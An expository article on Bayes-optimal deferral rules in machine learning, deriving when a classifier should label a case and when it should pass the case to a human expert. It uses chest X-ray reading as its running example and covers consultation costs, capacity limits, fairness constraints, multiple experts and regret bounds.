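# Bayes-optimal deferral rules: when a model should predict and when it should hand the decision to an expert

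## What does a system that can defer have to decide?

A classifier is a program that assigns a label to a case, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email, or "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia" for a chest X-ray. Most classifiers label every case they get. A system that can defer can instead pass a case to an expert, usually a person and sometimes a larger model, and use the expert's answer. A deferral rule determines which cases the system labels and which it passes on. The Bayes-optimal deferral rule has the smallest expected loss, under the true probabilities, of all rules that use the same inputs.

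The example here is a system that reads chest X-rays and may pass an image to a radiologist. Hospitals have reason to want one because many chest X-rays show nothing of note but still take up a radiologist's time. According to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), Louis Lind Plesner and colleagues in Denmark studied X-rays from 1,961 patients at four hospitals to estimate how many unremarkable X-rays an AI tool could clear without adding errors. A British group checked a commercial product against 82,761 reports. AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting* says the product reports by itself the X-rays it classifies as normal with high confidence. A radiologist still has to read the rest.

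### The setting and its vocabulary

In the example, the case x is the image plus anything else the model receives with it. The label y is the correct answer, such as "effusion" (fluid around the lung) or "no effusion". The model h produces an answer h(x), and the expert produces an answer m, which may be wrong. The deferral rule r(x), which many papers call the rejector, equals 0 when the model answers and 1 when the system defers. The system's coverage is the share of cases with r(x) = 0. A system with 70% coverage reads seven images in ten and sends the other three to the radiologist.

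Comparing deferral rules takes a score, and the simplest is 0-1 loss: 1 for a wrong final answer, 0 for a right one, no matter who gave it. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, write the expected loss of the whole system as

L(h, r) = E[ 1{h(x) ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = 0} + 1{m ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = 1} ]

Here 1{·} equals 1 if the statement in braces holds and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over cases, labels and expert answers. Only one of the two terms can be nonzero for any given case, so L is the system's error rate. L counts a missed tumour and a false alarm equally and leaves out the radiologist's time. A hospital would have to consider how harmful each error is and how much of the radiologist's time is used, but leaving these out makes the basic comparison easy to see.

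Deciding whether to defer means comparing two probabilities. The top-class probability p(x) is the true probability of the most likely label given x. If 90% of patients whose images look exactly like x have an effusion, then p(x) = 0.9, and a model that sees only x does best by answering "effusion", which is right 90% of the time. The expert accuracy a(x) is the probability that the expert is right on cases like x. The deferral margin is d(x) = a(x) − p(x), which is positive when the expert is more likely than the model to be right. Under 0-1 loss, the optimal rule, which the next section derives, defers when the margin is zero or more.

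Whether an expert is right has to be judged against some standard, and in radiology that standard is usually the judgment of other radiologists, because most chest conditions have no definitive test. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked five specialists for the probability of each finding and counted the finding as present if their average exceeded one half. Such panels often disagree. For the 500-image test set of CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays, *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) reports that all five radiologists saw atelectasis (a partly or fully collapsed lung) on 32 images, none saw it on 200, and they split on the other 268. So in this field a(x), the chance that the expert is right, is the chance that a radiologist agrees with a panel of radiologists.

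### Why average accuracy is not enough

Suppose a radiologist reads 700 images, 500 to check for an effusion and 200 to check for a rib fracture. The radiologist is right on 95% of the effusion images and 60% of the fracture images, which makes 475 + 120 = 595 right answers, or 85% overall. Suppose also that the model has a 90% chance of being right on each image of either kind.

| Who reads what | Right answers out of 700 | Accuracy |
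|---|---|---|
| Radiologist reads everything | 595 | 85.0% |
| Model reads everything | 630 | 90.0% |
| Radiologist reads effusions, model reads fractures | 655 | 93.6% |
| Radiologist reads fractures, model reads effusions | 570 | 81.4% |

Someone who compared only the two averages would give the model every image and lose 25 right answers. Handing over the wrong images would lose even more, because with the piles swapped, the pair scores below either reader working alone. The 60% is itself an average over obvious and hairline breaks, so a(x) is a function of the case rather than one number per category.

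How often real readers agree with a radiology report varies by finding. *CheXthought* (2026), a dataset of written reasoning by radiologists and trainees on chest X-rays, compares the readers' consensus with the original report on each image. The readers mentioned 82.5% of the effusions in those reports, 46.8% of the fractures and 37.4% of the pneumonias. Each original report was one radiologist's opinion, so these rates measure agreement, not accuracy. Some of the gap arises because findings like pneumonia have blurry definitions.

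*The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) gives a cleaner measurement, using photographs of the retina that several doctors had graded independently for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. Doctors set the reference grade by discussion. For each photograph, the researchers computed the share of doctors who disagreed with the reference and the model's probability of error. On average the model erred less often, at roughly 4% against the doctors' 5.5%, and it made no errors on about 40% of the photographs. But the doctors were less likely to err than the model on about 5% of the photographs, and the best division of labour lowered the error rate to roughly 3.5%. Only part of that gain came from sending photographs to the better reader, because doctors who no longer had to grade the easy photographs could also give extra opinions on the hard ones.

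Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, looked for the same thing in chest X-rays, and their result depends heavily on the choice of loss. Eight leading algorithms and three radiologists did about equally well at spotting atelectasis across 500 images. On 148 of those images, all eight algorithms answered "atelectasis". The radiologists did better there by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which gives no credit for answering the same thing every time, because they identified some of the patients without the condition. Under 0-1 loss, which counts all errors equally, the radiologists at best roughly tie with the algorithms on these images. The published rates are consistent with 106 images with atelectasis and 42 without, so the algorithms were right 106 times, while two of the radiologists were right 107 times and the third 97 times. A radiologist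 may well have a clear advantage on some of these images, but the group's average doesn't show which ones.

### True probability and reported confidence

A hospital never observes p(x). No two patients have exactly the same image, so nobody can count how often a given x goes with a given label. The hospital instead has the model's reported confidence, which is the model's estimate of its chance of being right. Two models may report 0.99 and 0.70 for the same image, but p(x) is the same for both because it depends only on the patients and the image.

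A model's chance of being right can also be lower than p(x). *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) surveys why models err. Sometimes the inputs do not determine the answer, perhaps because a relevant feature is missing. Images of sick and healthy patients then overlap, p(x) is low, and more training data will not help. A model may also be too simple for the pattern it has to learn, or it may be given an image unlike anything in its training data, such as one from a broken sensor. With an unfamiliar image, p(x) may be high while the model's chance of being right is low, and its reported confidence may not reflect this.

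A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, it is right on 90% of the images for which it reports 0.9, and the same holds at every other level. Deep neural networks are often poorly calibrated, and Raghu and colleagues had to build a correction before they could treat their network's output as an error probability.

An estimate can pass the test and still be useless for deciding which images to hand over. Alur and colleagues note that a predictor that outputs the overall average for everybody is calibrated. In the example above, the radiologist is right on 85% of the images, so it would be calibrated to give the radiologist an 85% chance of being right on every image.

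### What the expert knows and the model does not

Radiologists usually have more information than the image. Agarwal and colleagues explain that an opacity, a hazy patch on the X-ray, can be fluid, pus or blood. A persistent cough is evidence of pus from pneumonia; without a cough, cancer becomes more likely. The cough is recorded in the patient's history, which hospitals find hard to release for training, for legal and practical reasons. Mozannar and Sontag call this kind of extra knowledge side-information.

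For example, suppose 60% of patients with a given image x, which shows an opacity, have pneumonia. Then p(x) = 0.6, and even the best possible prediction from the image alone is right only 60% of the time. Suppose also that 90% of the pneumonia patients in this group have a cough, and 10% of the others do. A radiologist who answers "pneumonia" exactly when the patient has a cough is right for 90% of the group, so a(x) = 0.9. The margin is 0.3, and further training on images will not shrink it.

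An expert who sees only x, however, cannot beat p(x), because p(x) is by definition the best possible chance of being right given x. So an expert can outperform an ideal model only with side information. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) likewise notes that an expert with extra knowledge could outperform the Bayes-optimal classifier. A real model also makes mistakes of its own, so an expert can outperform it even without side information.

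Agarwal and colleagues measured how much the history helps in practice. They had 227 radiologists diagnose past cases with and without the history, and with and without the predictions of an AI that used only the image. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but the history still reduced the radiologists' average deviation from the panel's verdict by 4.0%. This effect is modest, though it is an average over all cases, and the history probably matters most where the image is ambiguous.

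When the model and the expert each know something the other does not, choosing between them discards information. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) gives a small example in which the model sees one feature and the expert sees another. Even an oracle that picks the correct answer whenever either of them has it still makes mistakes, because both are wrong on some cases. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) proposes an alternative in which the human makes every decision and the system chooses only what information to show.

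The radiologists' behaviour still supports deferral. Seeing the AI's predictions did not improve their average performance. They gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own reading, although both drew on the same image. Agarwal and colleagues found that when radiologists combine evidence this way, it is best to leave most cases either to the radiologist alone or to the AI alone.

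### From rejecting to deferring

The subject began with machines that read print. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, treated reading smudged characters as a problem in statistical decision theory. Chow's design had one channel for each character and an extra one for rejection, and one of its two criteria was the lowest error rate for a given rejection rate. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* traces the cost-based model to Chow's 1970 paper on the same problem. In that model, each rejection carries a fixed penalty, and the machine rejects a character when its top-class probability falls below a threshold that depends on the penalty but not on what happens to the character afterwards.

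In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) objected that someone has to decide the rejected cases, and that this decision-maker has strengths and weaknesses too. They imagine a melanoma detector that is unreliable on non-pigmented melanoma. With a fixed penalty for rejection, the model would pass those cases to the doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should answer despite its uncertainty. Madras and colleagues replaced the fixed penalty with the decision-maker's actual loss on each case and called the result "learning to defer". Rejection with a fixed penalty is then the special case in which the expert is equally reliable on every case.

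Raghu and colleagues turned this into a comparison of two estimates. They trained one extra network to predict the doctors' errors and another to predict the model's, then ranked the photographs by the difference. Mozannar and Sontag then proved the rule in its present form, in which the best classifier picks the most likely label and the best rejector defers when p(x) ≤ a(x). They also criticized training the classifier first and comparing afterwards, because a model of limited capacity will then use some of that capacity on cases the expert would have handled anyway. Mou and colleagues still start from the same rule.

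## When is it optimal to defer?

The loss L(h, r) is an average over cases. Suppose for now that the radiologist has time for any number of images and that the model can learn any answer for any image, so that the decision on one image doesn't limit the decisions on the others. The average is then lowest when the system chooses, for each x separately, the action with the smaller chance of error.

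### Deriving the rule

Fix a case x. If the model answers with label k, it is wrong with probability 1 − P(y = k | x). This is smallest for the most likely label, so a model that answers as well as possible errs with probability 1 − p(x). If the system defers, it errs with probability 1 − a(x). Deferring therefore lowers the chance of error by

(1 − p(x)) − (1 − a(x)) = a(x) − p(x) = d(x)

With a positive margin the system should defer, and with a negative margin the model should answer. At a margin of exactly zero both actions have the same chance of error, and either is optimal. Over all cases, the error rate is

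L = E[1 − p(x)] − E[r(x) · d(x)]

E[1 − p(x)] is the error rate of the best possible model without deferral, and E[r(x) · d(x)] is how much deferring reduces that rate. The reduction is largest when r(x) = 1 wherever the margin d(x) is positive and r(x) = 0 wherever it is negative.

Published versions of the rule differ on what to do when the model and the expert are equally likely to be right. Mozannar and Sontag defer, while Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, let the model answer. Both choices give the same error rate, but a hospital would presumably prefer to let the model answer because that saves the radiologist's time.

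An expert's accuracy can't be worked out from how often they give each answer. In the earlier example, 60% of patients with the same image have pneumonia, and the radiologist goes by the cough. The radiologist answers "pneumonia" for 58% of these patients and is right for 90% of all patients with this image. Someone who answered "pneumonia" for a random 58% would be right only 0.58 × 0.6 + 0.42 × 0.4 = 51.6% of the time.

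Disagreement among experts matters for a similar reason. If seven of ten radiologists would read an image correctly and the system sends it to one of the ten at random, a(x) is 0.7, even though a majority vote would be right. In *Differentiable Learning Under Triage*, Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021) prove a version of this for squared error, showing that replacing the experts' varied answers with their average biases the estimate of the system's loss.

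### An example with three labels

Suppose each image shows exactly one of three things: an effusion, atelectasis, or neither. Suppose also that the radiologist correctly labels 80% of effusions, 60% of atelectasis cases and 90% of images with neither, and that these rates are the same for all the images below. If the three labels have probabilities 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, the expert accuracy is 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.9 × 0.20 = 0.76.

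| Image | Effusion | Atelectasis | Neither | p(x) | a(x) | d(x) | Optimal action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.760 | +0.260 | Defer |
| B | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.785 | −0.065 | Answer "effusion" |
| C | 0.78 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.78 | 0.780 | 0 | Either |

The system defers image A and keeps image B, even though the radiologist is more accurate on B, because the model's chance of being right rises much more from A to B than the radiologist's does. If the three kinds of image are equally common, the model alone is wrong on 29.0% of them and the radiologist alone on 22.5%. The optimal rule is wrong on 20.3%, whether or not it defers C.

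### Chow's rule as a special case

In Chow's model, each rejected case incurs a fixed loss c. Replacing the expert's chance of error, 1 − a(x), with c gives the rule "reject when 1 − p(x) ≥ c", or equivalently when p(x) ≤ 1 − c. With c = 0.2, the machine rejects any case whose top-class probability is 0.8 or less. In the table above, it would reject A and C and keep B.

With two labels, the machine answers "positive" if the probability of a positive is above 0.8, answers "negative" if it is below 0.2, and rejects everything in between. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that applying this rule requires knowing only which of the three ranges the probability falls in. For example, the answer is "positive" whether the probability is 0.88 or 0.96.

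The cost of rejection can also vary from case to case. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule with a cost c(x) that depends on the case: reject when p(x) ≤ 1 − c(x). If c(x) is the expert's chance of error on the case, then 1 − c(x) = a(x), and Chow's rule is the deferral rule.

Hendrickx and colleagues note that if the penalty c for rejecting is high enough, it is better to always predict. The most likely of K labels has a probability of at least 1/K, so predicting it is wrong with probability at most 1 − 1/K, and the machine never rejects if c is above that limit. The limit is 0.5 for two labels and about 0.67 for three.

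Chow's 1970 paper, *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, also shows that the error rate can be calculated from the rejection rates alone, provided the machine uses the true probabilities. A case on the edge of rejection has a chance of error of exactly c, so at c = 0.2, rejecting one more case in a hundred removes 0.2 errors per hundred cases. If the rejection rate is known at every value of c, adding up these steps gives the error rate.

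### When the model is fixed and imperfect

So far we have assumed that the model always gives the most likely label. A real model sometimes gives another one, and its owner may be unable to change it. Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, note that retraining a modern pretrained model can be prohibitively expensive. If the model stays fixed, the rule should use the probability that its actual answer is right, q(x) = P(y = h(x) | x). The derivation is the same with q(x) in place of p(x), so the system should defer when a(x) ≥ q(x).

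For image B, an ideal model answers "effusion" and is right with probability 0.85. The radiologist is right with probability 0.785, so the system keeps the image. A weaker model might answer "atelectasis", which is right with probability 0.10, and the system should then defer. Because q(x) can never exceed p(x), a system with a weaker model should defer every case it would defer with an ideal model, and usually some more.

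The difference between p(x) and q(x) matters when the expert is a larger model. In *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) study cascades, in which a small model handles each input first and a larger one takes over if necessary. They prove that the best rule calls the larger model when its probability of being right exceeds the small model's by more than the cost of the call. If both models see the same x, neither can beat p(x), so any accuracy a cascade gains over the small model comes from correcting mistakes that an ideal model would not make.

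Researchers disagree about whether to leave the model fixed when they could instead train it for deferral. A model that can learn any answer for any image loses nothing by staying fixed, because the best label for one image does not depend on who reads the others. Okati and colleagues prove that when a model's capacity is limited, the best one for labelling every image is not the best one for a system that defers, unless the deferred images have no net influence on its parameters. Their proof supports Mozannar and Sontag's objection to separate training.

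Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, prefer separate training because a model that has learned to neglect the cases it usually defers will do badly on them when the experts are away. This objection to joint training is serious for a hospital whose radiologists are not always available, but weaker where an expert is always on call.

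### The rule depends on what the system can see

The rule is optimal among rules that use the same x. Suppose the hospital gives the model the patient's history, so that x now includes whether the patient has a cough. Among patients with the pneumonia-like image, 93% of those with a cough have pneumonia, and 86% of those without a cough don't have it. The model can now give the same answer as the radiologist in both groups, so the radiologist's margin over the model on these patients falls from 0.3 to zero.

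More information can also make deferral more useful. In the earlier example with 700 images, the model kept all 200 fracture images. Suppose half of these show obvious breaks and half show hairline breaks. The radiologist gets 95% of the obvious breaks right but only 25% of the hairline breaks, while the model gets 90% of each right. If the system can tell the two apart, it should defer the obvious breaks and keep the rest, which gives 95 + 90 = 185 right answers instead of 180. Extra information never makes the optimal rule worse when the rule is based on the true probabilities, because the rule that doesn't use the information is still available.

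The system that assigns a case may see only a summary of it. In *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (Wu, Kher and Smyth, 2026), the assignment depends on a compressed description of an image, while the person or model that labels the image may use every pixel. The optimal rule then compares each labeler's average accuracy over all images that share the same description.

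### Consultation costs

Consulting a radiologist uses valuable time, even when the radiologist is right. If each consultation costs c, the expected loss from deferring is 1 − a(x) + c, and the system should defer when d(x) exceeds c. When every error counts as 1, c is measured in errors, so a cost of 0.05 means that twenty consultations are worthwhile only if together they prevent more than one error. Mozannar and Sontag allow the cost to depend on the case, which would make sense if some images take much longer to read than others.

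The cost of a consultation can also depend on how busy the expert is. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) study a language model that can pass queries to a queue for human experts, and they assume the experts are always right. Each error, each review and each round that a query spends waiting has a cost. Deferring a query makes later ones wait longer, so the total cost of a deferral is the cost of the review plus the cost of the extra waiting. The optimal rule defers if the expected cost of the model's error is greater than this total, which changes with the length of the queue and the time left.

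Their formula for the cost of clearing a queue illustrates the size of this effect. Suppose the experts finish a query in half of all rounds, each waiting query costs 0.01 per round, and no more queries will arrive. Adding a query then costs 0.02 in waiting if the queue is empty and 0.10 if four queries are already waiting. If an error costs 1 and the review itself adds no cost, a query is worth adding to the empty queue when the model has less than a 98% chance of being right, and to the queue of four when that chance is below 90%.

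Saketos and colleagues tested a method built on this idea on medical exam questions, with a small Qwen language model giving the answers. Taking the queue into account made no difference when the experts could always finish a query before the next round, but it improved the results when they were slower.

### Limits on expert time

A hospital may find it easier to estimate how many images a radiologist can read in a day than how much each reading costs. Suppose it has 100 images and the radiologist can read 25.

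| Number of images | Margin of each | Deferred with no limit | Deferred with 25 readings | Errors avoided with 25 readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | +0.30 | 10 | 10 | 3.0 |
| 30 | +0.10 | 30 | 15 | 1.5 |
| 20 | +0.02 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | −0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With no limit on readings, the radiologist reads 60 images and the hospital avoids 6.4 errors on average. With only 25 readings, the hospital avoids the most errors by giving the radiologist the images with the largest margins. If the radiologist were reading an image with a margin of 0.02 while the model kept one with a margin of 0.10, swapping the two would avoid another 0.08 errors. After the first ten images, fifteen readings remain for thirty images with the same margin, so the system picks half of those images at random and avoids 4.5 errors on average.

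The limit works like a consultation cost of 0.10, because one more reading would avoid another 0.10 errors. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions, every limit on the share of deferred cases corresponds to some cost per deferral. Okati and colleagues give a formula for it. If b is the largest share of cases the expert can take, the right cutoff is the value of t, zero or more, that minimises

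t · b + E[max(d(x) − t, 0)]

With b = 0.25, this equals 0.064 at t = 0, 0.045 at t = 0.10 and 0.075 at t = 0.30. The minimum is at t = 0.10, where the value of 0.045 matches the 4.5 errors per hundred images that the hospital avoids. If the expert has time for every case with a positive margin, the cutoff is zero and the original rule applies. Okati and colleagues prove the result for any fixed model, replacing d(x) with the difference between the model's and the expert's expected losses.

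A cost per consultation and a limit on consultations can have different effects when many cases fall exactly at the cutoff. If a consultation costs 0.10, the thirty images with a margin of 0.10 are all ties, and each can go to either the model or the radiologist. If the radiologist is limited to 25 readings, exactly half of those thirty images must go to the radiologist. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* finds the same difference for rejection. With a fixed cost, any choice at the boundary is optimal, but with a required coverage, the target determines what share of the boundary cases the model accepts.

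Okati and colleagues' rule does not randomise and defers only cases strictly above the cutoff. In the example, it would send the radiologist ten images and leave fifteen readings unused. This hardly matters when every case has a slightly different margin, but it matters more when a system sorts cases into a few broad groups and has to treat each group as a whole.

*A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems* (Charusaie and Samadi, 2024) proves that finding the best rule without randomisation under a limit on expert time is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large instance quickly. The task is equivalent to the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items that fits in a bag. The items are groups of identical cases, and the bag's capacity is the expert's available time. Randomising removes the difficulty because it lets the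 system defer only part of a group.

So far the limit has been a maximum, but Wu and colleagues consider an exact share, such as a hospital policy that a model handles 90% of cases and a person handles the other 10%. The best rule still ranks cases by margin, but the cutoff can now be negative. If the radiologist in the example had to read 70 images, ten would come from the group with a margin of −0.05, and the hospital would make 0.5 more errors on average than if the radiologist read only 60.

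### Several constraints at once

Limited expert time is often only one of several constraints. A hospital might also want to limit how often the model answers on images unlike its training data, or how much the rate of positive diagnoses differs between two groups of patients. Charusaie and Samadi derive the optimal rule for any number of such constraints, as long as each one depends only on the case, the true label and the system's final answer or its decision to defer.

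Charusaie and Samadi start from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about statistical tests. Among all tests with a given rate of false alarms, the one that detects the most compares a ratio of two probabilities with a fixed threshold. They extend the lemma from two options to many, where the options are deferral and each label the model could give. An option's score is its chance of being right, minus a penalty for each constraint in proportion to how much of the limit the option uses up. The system takes the option with the highest score and randomises between ties. When the only constraint is a limit on expert time, only deferral carries a penalty, and the rule is again to defer when the margin exceeds a cutoff.

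A fairness constraint can change both the model's answer and the decision to defer. Suppose two groups are the same size, the rate of positive answers is too high in group 1, and limiting the gap between the groups' rates leads to a penalty of 0.10 for each positive answer in group 1 and a reward of 0.10 for each one in group 0. Say a person in group 1 has a positive label with probability 0.52, and the expert is right with probability 0.51 and answers "positive" 20% of the time.

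| Option | Chance of being right | Charge | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model answers "positive" | 0.52 | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| Model answers "negative" | 0.48 | 0 | 0.48 |
| Defer to the expert | 0.51 | 0.02 | 0.49 |

The constraint changes the system's decision from answering "positive" to deferring, although the expert's accuracy has not changed. A hospital could not get this rule by making the model fair first and adding deferral afterwards, because the rule has to compare the score for deferring with the adjusted scores of the labels. Charusaie and Samadi also point out that a fair model and a fair expert can form an unfair system when they handle different selections of cases.

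They tested the method on three datasets. The first, COMPAS, covers 7,214 criminal defendants and includes human predictions of reoffending for 1,000 of them. There, the method produced smaller gaps between white and non-white defendants than two earlier methods did, but it was not necessarily more accurate when the gap didn't matter. On 24,802 tweets, it kept the difference in how often tweets in African-American and other dialects were flagged within the chosen limits, though a stricter limit lowered accuracy. It also met its limits on income data from the American Community Survey, but the expert was simulated to be 85% accurate for white people and 60% accurate for everyone else.

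### Several experts

When there are several experts, expert j has accuracy a_j(x) on case x. *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick, 2023) shows that, under 0-1 loss, the system should defer to the most accurate expert for the case if that expert is more likely to be right than the model. If the model has a 75% chance of being right on an image, a general radiologist 80% and a chest specialist 88%, the image should go to the specialist. Adding another reader with 70% accuracy would not change that decision.

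This assumes that the system asks only one expert. Verma and colleagues consider that sensible when each opinion has its own fee, but less so when asking several people costs little more than asking one. If three radiologists are each right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question and their errors are independent, their majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. Radiologists reading the same image tend to make some of the same mistakes, so the real gain is likely to be smaller. The rule can treat a panel as another expert with its own accuracy and cost.

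If one specialist is the best reader of every image, the rule sends every image to that specialist, which Alves and colleagues call clearly unfeasible. Wu and colleagues show that when each reader must take a fixed share of the cases, the best rule subtracts a penalty (a "shadow price") from each reader's accuracy, based on how scarce that reader's time is, and picks the reader with the highest result. If the penalty is 0.10 for the specialist, 0.01 for the general radiologist and zero for the model, the adjusted figures are 0.78, 0.79 and 0.75. The image then goes to the general radiologist, which leaves the specialist time for images where the specialist's advantage in accuracy is greater.

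Nobody knows these penalties in advance, so Wu and colleagues adjust them as cases arrive. A reader's penalty rises after each case the reader gets and falls gradually otherwise, at a rate that depends on the reader's target share.

Alves and colleagues instead assign a whole batch of cases together, such as a day's work. They object to fixed consultation costs because staff work different schedules and take days off, so a cost that balances the workload on one day may not do so on another. Assigning the batch together also avoids mistakes that are easy to make when each case goes to the best reader still free.

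| | Image 1 | Image 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reader A is right with probability | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Reader B is right with probability | 0.90 | 0.60 |

If reader A takes image 1, reader B has to take image 2, and the expected number of right answers is 0.95 + 0.60 = 1.55. The opposite assignment gives 0.90 + 0.90 = 1.80. Reader A is better at both images, but the total is higher because A's advantage is 0.30 on image 2 and only 0.05 on image 1.

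### Unequal costs of errors

All these comparisons count a missed disease and a false alarm equally. Suppose a miss has a loss of 10 and a false alarm has a loss of 1, and consider patients whose images indicate a 15% chance of disease. The radiologist detects 90% of the patients in this group who have the disease (a sensitivity of 0.9) and correctly clears 80% of those who don't (a specificity of 0.8). The expert accuracy is 0.15 × 0.9 + 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.815. The top-class probability is 0.85, so the margin is −0.035, and under 0-1 loss the model should answer "healthy".

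| Per 1,000 such patients | Misses | False alarms | Errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model answers "healthy" | 150 | 0 | 150 | 1,500 |
| Model answers "disease" | 0 | 850 | 850 | 850 |
| Radiologist decides | 15 | 170 | 185 | 320 |

These costs change the model's own best answer to "disease", even though that answer will usually be wrong. Its expected cost is 0.85 per patient, compared with 1.5 for "healthy". The radiologist's expected cost is only 0.32, so the system should defer, even if a consultation adds a cost of up to 0.53. The radiologist makes more errors than a model that always answers "healthy", but misses far fewer cases of disease.

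In general, a model should defer when the expected loss of its answer exceeds that of the expert's by at least the penalty for consulting the expert. Soen and colleagues state this rule for a fixed model and any loss function. If the model can choose its answer, the comparison uses the label with the lowest expected loss, which may not be the most likely label.

When the two kinds of error have unequal costs, the expert's accuracy alone is not enough to decide whether to defer. Another radiologist with the same accuracy of 0.815 might detect only 30% of the patients with the disease and clear about 91% of the others. That radiologist's decisions would have an average cost of 1.13 per patient, so the model should make the prediction. A hospital therefore has to estimate how often its radiologists make each kind of error on cases like x.

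For deferral to be optimal, the loss from a miss must also lie within a certain range. With the loss from a false alarm still set at 1, deferring to the first radiologist is best when the loss from a miss is between about 1.3 and 45. Below that range, expected loss is lower if the model answers "healthy". Above it, the radiologist's 15 misses per thousand add so much loss that it is best to treat every such patient as having the disease.

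Alves and colleagues tested deferral with both unequal error costs and limited staff time, using the detection of fraudulent bank account applications. In their main setting, a missed fraud cost about as much as 17.5 wrongly rejected applications. They gave costly cases more weight both when training the model and when estimating the analysts' accuracy, then assigned each batch of cases within the analysts' limits. The method lowered the cost of errors by 8.4% on average across settings with different cost ratios and numbers of alerts. The nine analysts were simulated because large public datasets with decisions by several people are scarce. The size of the saving therefore depends on how realistic the simulated errors were.

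## Why can a small change flip the decision, and what does a flip cost?

A deferral rule has only two outputs, so its decision cannot change gradually as the expert becomes more accurate. Suppose the model's top-class probability is 0.82 for each X-ray in a group. The model should answer if the radiologist's accuracy on the group is 0.80 and defer if it is 0.83, so a difference of three percentage points changes who reads every image.

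### The decision jumps but the error rate does not

The lowest achievable chance of error on a case is the smaller of 1 − p(x) and 1 − a(x). With p(x) = 0.82, it depends on the expert's accuracy as follows.

| Expert accuracy | Margin | Optimal action | Error if the model answers | Error if the expert decides | Lowest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.78 | −0.04 | Answer | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
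| 0.80 | −0.02 | Answer | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 0.82 | 0 | Either | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 0.83 | +0.01 | Defer | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 0.85 | +0.03 | Defer | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The lowest error stays at 0.18 until the expert's accuracy reaches the model's 0.82, then falls without jumping, by one percentage point for each point of expert accuracy. If p(x) and a(x) each change by at most 0.03, the lowest error also changes by at most 0.03. If the radiologist's accuracy rose to 0.83 and the system kept using the model, it would be wrong on 18% of these images instead of 17%.

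With a consultation cost, the decision flips where the model's expected loss exceeds the expert's by that cost, instead of where the two are equal. The rule's expected loss, which now includes the consultation cost, is still continuous at that point.

A limit on expert time can also flip a decision, because the cutoff depends on the other cases. In the earlier example, the radiologist could read 25 of 100 images, and fifteen of the images read had a margin of 0.10. If ten more images with a margin of 0.30 arrived, ten of those fifteen would go to the model instead, although nothing about them had changed.

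### What a wrong assignment costs

Regret is the expected loss of a rule minus the expected loss of the optimal rule. Let r*(x) be the optimal rule. The previous section showed that a rule's error rate is E[1 − p(x)] − E[r(x) · d(x)]. Subtracting the optimal rule's error rate from that of another rule r(x) leaves

L(r) − L(r*) = E[ (r*(x) − r(x)) · d(x) ]

Cases on which the two rules agree contribute nothing. If r keeps a case that it should defer, the bracket is 1 and the margin is positive. If r defers a case that it should keep, the bracket is −1 and the margin is negative, so the product is again positive. Therefore

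regret = E[ |d(x)| · 1{r(x) ≠ r*(x)} ]

Each wrongly assigned case adds the size of its margin to the expected number of errors. If a rule assigns 40 of 1,000 cases wrongly and their margins average 0.05 in size, it makes, on average, two more errors than the optimal rule.

The identity comes from ordinary classification. In *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers under the margin condition*, Audibert and Tsybakov (2014) use it for a choice between two labels, where a wrong choice raises the chance of error by the difference between the labels' probabilities. For deferral, the two options are the model and the expert. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) prove a version for several experts, in which the regret on a case is the best option's chance of being right minus the chosen option's chance.

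The formula with d(x) assumes that the model gives the most likely label when it answers. A model that sometimes gives another label loses a further p(x) − q(x) on each case it keeps, where q(x) is the chance that its answer is right. This loss comes from the model's mistakes, and better handoffs can remove only part of it.

### How accurate the estimates need to be

A real system has to use an estimated margin, which may differ from d(x). It assigns a case wrongly only if the estimate and the true margin fall on opposite sides of zero, or one of them is exactly zero. The estimation error must then be at least as large as the margin itself, a step that Audibert and Tsybakov also use in their proof. So if the estimate is within ε of the truth for every case, only cases with margins of at most ε can go to the wrong place, and each of them costs at most ε:

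regret ≤ ε · P(|d(x)| ≤ ε)

If the estimated margins are accurate to within 0.03 and 10% of cases have margins that small, regret is at most 0.3 percentage points, or 30 extra errors in 10,000 cases. If no case has a margin of 0.03 or less, the system makes no wrong assignments. A weaker bound needs only the average error. If estimated margins are off by 0.03 on average, regret is at most 3 percentage points.

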